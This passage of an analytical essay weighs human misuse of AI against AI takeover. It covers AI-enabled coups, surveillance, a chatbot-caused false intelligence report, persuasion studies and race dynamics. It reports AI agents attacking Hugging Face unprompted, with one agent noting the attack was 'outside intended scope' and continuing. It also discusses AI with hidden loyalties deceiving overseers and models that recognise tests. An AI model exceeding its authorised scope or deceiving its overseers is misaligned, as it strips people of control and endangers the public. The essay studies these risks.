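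Reeves, who doesn't start out as a tyrant, acts because he fears the Pentagon will turn his work into a weapon. He sends in the robots when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Screening out ambitious people would therefore not be enough, since someone who sincerely thought he was preventing a war might do the same.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for an AI takeover, and calls the number "very made up". When Filan asked how he reached it, Davidson suggested two uncertain steps, each with perhaps a 40% chance, which gives 16% for both. He then wondered whether he should go higher because a company and a president could each try. The figure is best taken as a sign that Davidson, who has studied both dangers, cannot call one much more likely than the other. He considers takeover the more important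 problem overall, but thinks an extra person would do more good working on coups because so few people do.

### Who is best placed to try

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks four possible culprits by the severity of the threat. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from using its army and spies against its own people. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres come third because they could seize the data centres and the AI running on them. AI companies come fourth. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with many millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash, but they lack a state's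 legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei runs one of those companies, and he admits that it is awkward to put them on the list. His remedies also suit Anthropic's business. He wants to deny China advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and to supply AI to democratic governments, which are Anthropic's customers. These interests don't make his ranking wrong, but they make it weak evidence of how dangerous AI companies are compared with governments.

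Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the main threats. It does not single out China, in large part because it asks who could overthrow a government, including a democratic one. The Chinese leadership already governs China, so AI would help it stay in power and perhaps dominate other countries. Davidson agrees that rulers of countries like China and Russia are very likely to use AI in this way, because they have already removed most checks on their power.

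Within democracies, Amodei most fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. Companies can easily make such promises, but outsiders will struggle to check them unless auditors can see how the companies use their computers.

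Few companies now control the most capable AI. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and the same three companies have the strongest public models in December 2026. Forethought expects the number of leading companies to fall, because the largest training runs will soon cost over a billion dollars each and because a developer whose AI improves itself could get far ahead of the others.

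Control inside the companies is also held by few people. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how the votes will work. A trust whose members may not directly own Anthropic stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, because they hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. They keep this power even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. They lose it only if the number of co-founders in the joint company stays below three for 90 days.

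This arrangement could protect the company from investors who want it to cut corners on safety. But ordinary shareholders could not stop the founders if the founders were the problem, and shareholder votes don't determine who can use an unrestricted model. The trust could stop the founders by changing the board, if it noticed in time. Amodei himself doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to prevent things like fraud, is adequate for AI companies.

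### Would rivals stop it?

The most natural objection is that other people will have powerful AI too. One company's models can expose plotting by another's, and if a country builds a drone army, its neighbours will too. The arms industry offers a good precedent. Davidson knows of no case in which a weapons manufacturer used its own products to stage a coup, and he gives two reasons: soldiers loyal to the law operate the weapons, and no single manufacturer supplies all the weapons. AI could remove the first protection, but the second would remain as long as several companies supplied the army. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could steer each robot while another's could shut it down.

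Rivals help much less against a president. An opposition party may have excellent AI, but it cannot install that AI in the government's robots, and no AI can give the party legal authority to issue orders. Foreign rivals help least. Amodei warns that several powers could each have strong AI, fail to conquer one another, and still crush dissent at home, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He is also not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror with AI. AI might find the submarines that carry them, or help to take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, so that there is never a moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. Hadshar raises a concern similar to this last one in an interview with Qureshi, where she argues that power could become concentrated gradually, without a deliberate grab, and that this could be as dangerous as a coup.

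Open-weight models spread capability more widely than any company's sales do. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. They let journalists, opposition parties and small countries use capable AI that no American executive can switch off, which makes a monopoly on strategic advice less likely. The delay matters more when progress is faster. If some useful ability doubled every year, a model six months behind would have about 70% of the leading model's ability. If it doubled every month, that would fall to less than 2%. Downloading a model also doesn't provide military forces or the data centre needed to run a million copies of it.

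### Factories and disobedient machines

Building an army takes factories, fuel, metal and years of work by people who would talk about it. Forethought agrees that this is why nobody can raise a secret private army today, but argues that AI could design the weapons and robots could build them, so the work would be faster and involve few witnesses. In one scenario, a company first builds a huge, legal industry of general-purpose robots, and switches to making tiny armed drones only when the government tries to break it up.

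A government would know about a business worth trillions of dollars, though, and would have years to regulate it, inspect it or insist on a share of control. The private army is therefore the least convincing of Forethought's routes. The others avoid this problem by using force the state already has. A president can command it, a supplier can corrupt it, and a hacker can hijack part of it, which may be enough if the rest does not intervene.

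Even those routes are harder than they look in the scenarios. Davidson notes that a real automated army would contain hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and that military engineers already look for foreign sabotage. Keeping one hidden loyalty intact across all those systems and checks might be impossible. This difficulty applies mainly to a coup by a company, since a president could openly ask for control.

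The scenarios also assume AI that does exactly what its master wants, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not obey theirs. Forethought replies that a plotter only has to believe his AI is obedient. If he is wrong, the coup may still succeed at first, but the AI may then take power from him.

Filan hoped this prospect would frighten company leaders off. Anyone who can build an AI that deceives the whole army should wonder whether it is also deceiving him. A chief executive who was 95% sure of its loyalty would be accepting a 5% chance of helping an AI takeover, even though he already has a comfortable life. Davidson disagreed, arguing that the company could keep some tests it had never trained the AI to pass. If the AI passed those too, its makers would have some reason to trust it. But he accepted that a company worried about misalignment would be slower to push its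 AI into the armed forces, which would make a coup harder.

People who attempt coups are not cautious enough to be deterred by one chance in 20. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half failed, and the plotters were often imprisoned or killed.

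## How people use AI to harm others now

Governments, armies, criminals and political campaigners already use AI against other people, although nobody yet has the machines needed for most kinds of AI-enabled coup. The evidence is best where researchers could run an experiment or compare many places. Evidence about war and crime comes mostly from what officials, companies and anonymous sources choose to disclose.

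### Facial recognition and protest in China

China provides some of the best measurements of a government using AI to control its own population. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. According to ScienceBlog, their data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

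The second finding was harder to establish because protests often die down by themselves. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects protests but doesn't depend on what a local government has bought. People protest more on fine days, but this increase was smaller in places with more facial recognition. Other police measures could explain part of the difference if governments introduced them at the same time. The records of unrest also come from news reports, so censorship may account for some of the apparent calm.

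The companies that won these contracts went on to innovate more, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. MIT News describes a cycle in which AI quells dissent and increases the country's ability to innovate. This weakens the hope that repressive governments will fall behind in technology.

The study's data end before chatbots became common. Language models can extend surveillance from people's faces to what they write. In an October 2025 threat report, OpenAI described users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies who had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media and for warning police about travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI banned the accounts. These requests are much weaker evidence than the comparison of protests, because they don't establish that anyone built the tools or that the tools worked.

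### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the main dispute over AI surveillance has been about which uses AI companies permit. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

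Amodei argued in a public statement that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law had fallen behind on surveillance. US agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore allow this kind of surveillance.

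The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that suppliers should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Fortune (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the dispute, as wanting "the same exact terms" for every AI company because he needed more than one supplier.

Both sides had a reasonable point. It is odd for a company to set limits on the army when voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. But if software replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part, a company's refusal is one of the few checks left.

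The government responded by announcing a ban on Anthropic's technology across all federal agencies. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, meaning a product that could endanger the systems that depend on it, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first penalties. A senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned over the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Meanwhile the armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

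Anthropic sued in March, and two courts have since ruled differently in separate cases. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally. She wrote that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for the company's "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but blocked the wider campaign, which included telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

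On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in Anthropic's narrower case. The court held that there was "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in the Pentagon's systems, so the Pentagon could exclude it under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

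Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the military might do with AI, so it isn't a recorded case of misuse. But it shows that one company's refusal achieves little when a competitor will sign. Anthropic lost a customer, and its refusal delayed the Pentagon, which had built Claude deeply into its work, but the Pentagon could still get capable AI.

### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

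In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the warning was false and that AI had helped produce it.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format for an intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Military aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely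 at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

The chatbot malfunctioned, but over-reliance made the mistake dangerous. The analyst did not notice the false conclusion, and commanders treated the report as accurate. Chatbots are well known to make mistakes, and a mistake that somebody catches before it is used does no harm. The incident was not misuse, because the analyst wanted a correct answer.

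The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the sources also told CNN that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common rules for catching them. More careful analysts might not be enough to prevent such errors. In Wharton business school research described by Defense One (2026), people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

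People also make deadly targeting errors without AI. After a US missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the humans who had compiled the target lists, not AI, as many critics had suspected, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Those humans had missed subtle changes that AI would probably have noticed.

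Nobody can say how often AI contributes to such errors. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. Until armed forces record when they use AI in strikes, the public will mostly learn about leaked cases.

### Hackers, spies and fraudsters

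AI companies publish reports about the criminals and spies they catch using their products. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group pretended to be doing legitimate security testing and used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

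If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations. But that share is a poor measure of the harm, because the attackers got into only a few of their targets and some of the passwords Claude reported did not work. People also made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack.

Criminals benefit in a similar way. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, which would once have taken a team, and then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had shut down more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024, and that they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out.

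In a case from September 2026, AI helped with military intelligence. According to Schuler, Anthropic stopped a user with links to Iran who had used Claude to build software that tracked US naval forces from public information. The user also had Claude look for weaknesses in ships' communications and control equipment. Much of this material was already public, so AI probably helped mainly by saving labour.

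These reports are useful but hard to generalise from. A company sees only its own customers, cannot watch people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and chooses which cases to publish. Outsiders cannot check a figure such as 80–90%. A rise in published cases could mean more crime, better detection or a company that wants to look vigilant. A person chose the purpose in all of the cases above, whereas the agents began the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face on their own.

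### Can a chatbot teach a novice to make a virus?

Many people fear that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

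The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The comparison is weak because so few people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to 2.6 times that level. Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

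Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

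An uplift of 1.4 would raise one person's chance of success only from 5% to 7%, but if 1,000 people with the same 5% chance tried, it would produce about 20 extra successes. The danger therefore depends on how many people want to make such a weapon as well as on how much AI helps each of them. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

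Later models could be more helpful for several reasons. Models from mid-2025 often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, but Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer of these errors. Many participants also used AI poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. People are getting better at using AI, and software that runs laboratory equipment could replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked.

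That manual skill may be the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. AI makes a much larger difference in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and more than 17% with it. The trial is good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn most novices into virologists, but it does not rule out that the models of late 2026 could contribute seriously, or that AI could help people who already have laboratory skills.

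### Persuasion in the open

AI is already better than expert humans at changing people's minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included former world debating champions, who chose the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

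| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also bad at telling which persuaders were making things up.

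In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This shows that AI can affect behaviour as well as survey answers, although giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

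Political campaigns already have other ways to persuade people, so the relevant question is how much AI adds to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a chatbot has to get people into a conversation first, whereas an advertisement reaches people who never asked for it.

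### Persuasion in secret

A company could have its chatbot slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok did this clumsily, bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for three months. For the last eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

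Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary between people. The single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero.

The two studies' results are therefore compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once people are discussing a political question with an AI that is trying to persuade them. They did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI, but the AI argued its position openly. Velez and colleagues also measured how often such a discussion happens. Their chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after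 the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. After adjusting for the people whom the covert arguments never reached, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of 0.36. The covert arguments were also shorter, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open arguments.

Timing probably also matters. Participants in the open conversation gave their opinions right afterwards, while those in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in the British study, only about 0.05 would remain after some months. The covert effect would presumably fade too, but the lasting difference between the two methods may be much smaller than the headline difference.

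Covert persuasion also carries a commercial risk. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, since anyone can compare a chatbot's answers over time. But Velez and colleagues steered the chatbot only with written instructions, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive. They acknowledge that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

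### Counting harms and ranking dangers

These studies and reports support the view that misuse is common but mostly limited in scale. Most cases involve old kinds of harm, such as fraud, spying and propaganda, which AI makes cheaper or faster. The findings can't be combined into a total, because a count of banned accounts, an experiment with students and a leak from the military cover different things, and none of them includes successful misuse that stayed secret.

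Even a perfect count of harms would mostly describe the frequent ones, and the worst dangers are rare. Suppose AI-assisted attacks that each kill a million people happen at random, once every 20 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the four years since chatbots became popular would be about 82%, so their absence would be almost no evidence against the danger. Yet such attacks would kill an average of 50,000 people a year, which could be far more than all everyday misuse combined.

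People do more harm with AI today than AI agents do on their own, which is a good reason to spend money on preventing fraud and hacking now. But it is weak evidence about whether human misuse or AI takeover will be the worse danger in ten years, particularly since the models and the number of people who rely on them are changing quickly.

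## Whether the danger from people can be separated from the danger from AI

The best argument that people are the main risk comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024. His argument concerns the period just before AI can act for itself, not the harm people do with AI today.

### The year before AI acts for itself

In *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (2024), Acemoglu supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that outperforms all humans at most mental work, arrives in, say, 2040, and that AI cannot act on its own until then. A year earlier, AI is already extremely capable, and a company owns it. If that company wanted to destroy democracy and enslave people, it could use its AI to do so, and the AI's safeguards against malicious use would not stop it because the company controls them. The disaster people fear from AGI could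 therefore happen before AGI exists.

Corporation X might also do this damage unintentionally, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality is too great for democracy to work properly. Acemoglu doubts that a rival Corporation Y would help, since competition could make both companies more ruthless. He concludes that solving alignment would not make people safe, and that they need much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies and the governments that control AI.

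That conclusion is sound, but the argument shows which danger comes first, not which is larger. The blog post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* answers an article in which Acemoglu told readers to worry about AI's present harms instead of evil superintelligence. The post compares his advice to arguing that nobody needs to fear famine in 2100 because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes.

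Suppose there is a 5% chance that Corporation X seizes power in the year before T and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance in each later year that AI does. People are the earlier danger, but AI is the greater one, because the chance of an AI takeover over the next 30 years is about 25%. People would be the greater danger if their chance of seizing power stayed at 5% a year, and Acemoglu's argument doesn't rule that out. The order also matters because if Corporation X seized power first, it would decide how carefully to build later AI.

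The argument also needs a clear line between the time when people control AI and the time when AI acts for itself. Acemoglu wrote that if AI became self-acting before AGI, the day it did so would count as T. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents chose to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice. By his definition, T may already have passed, although people still control most of what AI does. The two periods overlap, so people and AI can be dangerous at the same time.

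Acemoglu's position has changed. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still deny that AI has real abilities. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) accepts that current models do misaligned things and calls preventing rogue superintelligence "the more urgent challenge". He still asks whose objectives AI should serve, because the interests of AI executives differ from those of workers. He also sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better, which would make the danger from AI depend partly on what people at those companies do.

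### Knives, guns and agents

In his 2024 article, Acemoglu treats AI like any other technology that people can use for good or bad. He writes that no amount of safety research would have prevented someone from using a car as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. People often make the same point about knives and guns, arguing that the danger is the person holding the weapon because the weapon has no purpose of its own.

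Even for weapons this is only half right. On 14 December 2012, a man with a knife injured 23 children at a primary school in Chenpeng, China, all of whom survived. The same day, a man with guns killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Both men set out to hurt children, but their weapons greatly affected how many died.

Another reason the comparison fails is that AI agents, unlike tools, choose their means. A man with a knife picks the victim, the moment and the method, whereas someone who gives an agent a task picks the goal and the agent works out the steps, some of which the person may have forbidden. Acemoglu quotes the reasoning of an agent that noted the Hugging Face attack was "outside intended scope" and then continued with it.

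An AI agent is more like an employee than a tool. If a debt collector breaks a customer's window, his employer may have to pay for it, but nobody would call the collector a mere tool. However, a court cannot punish an AI agent as it can the collector, so all the legal responsibility falls on people.

It is easy to confuse responsibility with cause. People would be legally responsible even if an AI system killed millions against the wishes of everyone who built it. If that responsibility is enough to make people the main risk, the claim that they are the main risk is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to prevent.

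In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that with machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function", the measure that the system is trained to improve. People who rate a model's answers during training also put their own judgement into it, and users may not notice the resulting biases. But developers can choose the measure without choosing what the system will do. If they reward finished tasks, they may get an agent that cheats to finish them. Gans accepts this, and he rejects Acemoglu's suggestion that the problem is "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, since an AI system could be both distorted and superintelligent.

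### When a disaster needs two causes

Suppose a disaster happens only if a company releases an AI system recklessly and the system is also misaligned. The chance of a reckless release is 50%, the chance of misalignment is 20%, and the two are independent:

chance of disaster = 50% × 20% = 10%

Halving the recklessness reduces the risk from 10% to 5% (25% × 20%), and so does halving the misalignment (50% × 10%). Eliminating either one would prevent the disaster. All of the risk could therefore be truthfully blamed on reckless people or on misaligned AI, so it makes no sense to ask which of them is "the" cause.

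It does make sense to ask whether recklessness or misalignment is cheaper to reduce. If halving recklessness would take $1 billion spent on inspectors, and halving misalignment would take $5 billion of research, inspectors are the better place to start. Doing both would reduce the risk from 10% to 2.5%. The research would then remove only 2.5 percentage points, instead of the 5 it would remove alone, because inspectors would already have prevented half of the disasters.

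Recklessness and misalignment probably go together, because a company that releases systems recklessly is likely to train them carelessly too. Suppose half of companies are reckless, and 35% of their systems are misaligned, compared with 5% of careful companies' systems. The overall rate of misalignment is then 20%. If a disaster requires both a reckless company and a misaligned system, its chance is 17.5%, up from 10% if the two causes were independent. Halving the share of reckless companies would also make the AI itself safer, by reducing the overall rate of misalignment from 20% to 12.5%.

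Careful companies can also fail. If the original figures hold, but one misaligned system in five gets past even a careful company's tests and causes the disaster, the risk is 12%. Halving the recklessness reduces it to 8%, and halving the misalignment reduces it to 6%. The better AI systems become at recognising tests, the more this case matters, and it favours technical research over better conduct by companies.

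Other disasters need only one of the two causes. A coup with perfectly obedient AI requires no misalignment at all.

### How a race leaves a solvable problem unsolved

Competition gives companies a reason to be reckless even if they know the danger. In this invented example, two companies can each release a model now or first spend three months on safety tests. The winner gets a market worth $100 billion, and a disaster would cost each company $200 billion. The chance of disaster is 2% if both companies test, 6% if only one does and 10% if neither does. A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them has an 80% chance of winning. If both do the same thing, their chances are equal. The table shows what one company would make on average.

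| | Rival runs the tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs the tests | $46 billion | $8 billion |
| Company skips the tests | $68 billion | $30 billion |

The company makes $22 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip them. Each then expects $30 billion instead of the $46 billion it would expect if both ran the tests, and a disaster is five times as likely. The tests work, so the engineers have solved the technical problem, but neither company runs them. The public has even more reason to want the tests than the companies do, because a disaster could cost everyone else far more than $400 billion.

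Many people in the industry describe their own position similarly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It states that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together, which they said the world still lacked.

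Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. In the invented example, evaluators would tell each company whether its rival was running the tests.

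Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and if one large company keeps going, the others have a reason to hurry.

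The same problem exists between countries. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over authoritarian states, mainly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He would like to gain a year or two for safety research. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones, so by his reasoning democracies probably cannot gain that much time unless China also slows down or the democracies' lead grows.

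David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, he would see their proposal as an attempt at "regulatory capture", or getting rules that suit the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself, but he blames the race on the lack of rules. He points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow the race, is currently winning it.

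Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also says the right choices could make AI's risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts such claims more than he argues for them.

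The race to build AI supports the claim that people are the danger, since they could choose to stop. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that the technology doesn't require companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale. But a race to build AI is more dangerous than a race to sell phones, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

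Fear of other people also keeps developers racing to build powerful AI. Amodei argues against stopping partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If he is right about those states, hurrying reduces the danger from people but increases the danger from AI.

### How a coup could lead to an AI takeover

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups led its readers to debate whether a human seizure of power would make an AI takeover more or less likely. Such a coup could make an AI takeover easier, because the plotter has to trust AI with weapons, communications and plans. The plotter can't ask many people to watch the AI, since most of them would oppose the coup. If the AI were misaligned, it would already have the power it needed to take over, and few people would be able to stop it.

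The AI might keep the new ruler in place as long as he was useful, perhaps because foreign governments preferred to deal with a human. He would believe he was in charge, and it would be hard to say whether a person or an AI had taken power.

Some readers drew the opposite conclusion, that a coup might make humanity safer if a dictator is less bad than rule by a misaligned AI and the coup ends the race between companies. If an AI seized power and then handed it to the plotter, that would also be some evidence that it was aligned with him.

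This argument depends on how much a coup would reduce the chance of an AI takeover, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a coup would destroy 10% of humanity's long-term prospects, a takeover would destroy all of them, and the chance of a takeover without a coup is 15%. The expected loss without a coup is then 15%. A coup that removed every chance of a takeover would reduce the loss to 10%. But if the chance of a takeover were still 10% after the coup, the expected loss would be 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%. The coup would reduce the expected loss only if it brought the chance of a takeover below about 5.6%.

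That is a lot to expect from a ruler who has just handed his army to an AI system and may still be racing other countries. The assumed loss of 10% is also low for a dictatorship, particularly if AI lets the dictator and his chosen successors rule for ever.

### Whether AI should do as it is told

Protecting against one danger can increase the other. An AI system that always obeys the person in charge will not pursue aims of its own, but it will also obey a tyrant. To refuse a tyrant, it would have to judge for itself which orders are wrong, and its judgement may be bad.

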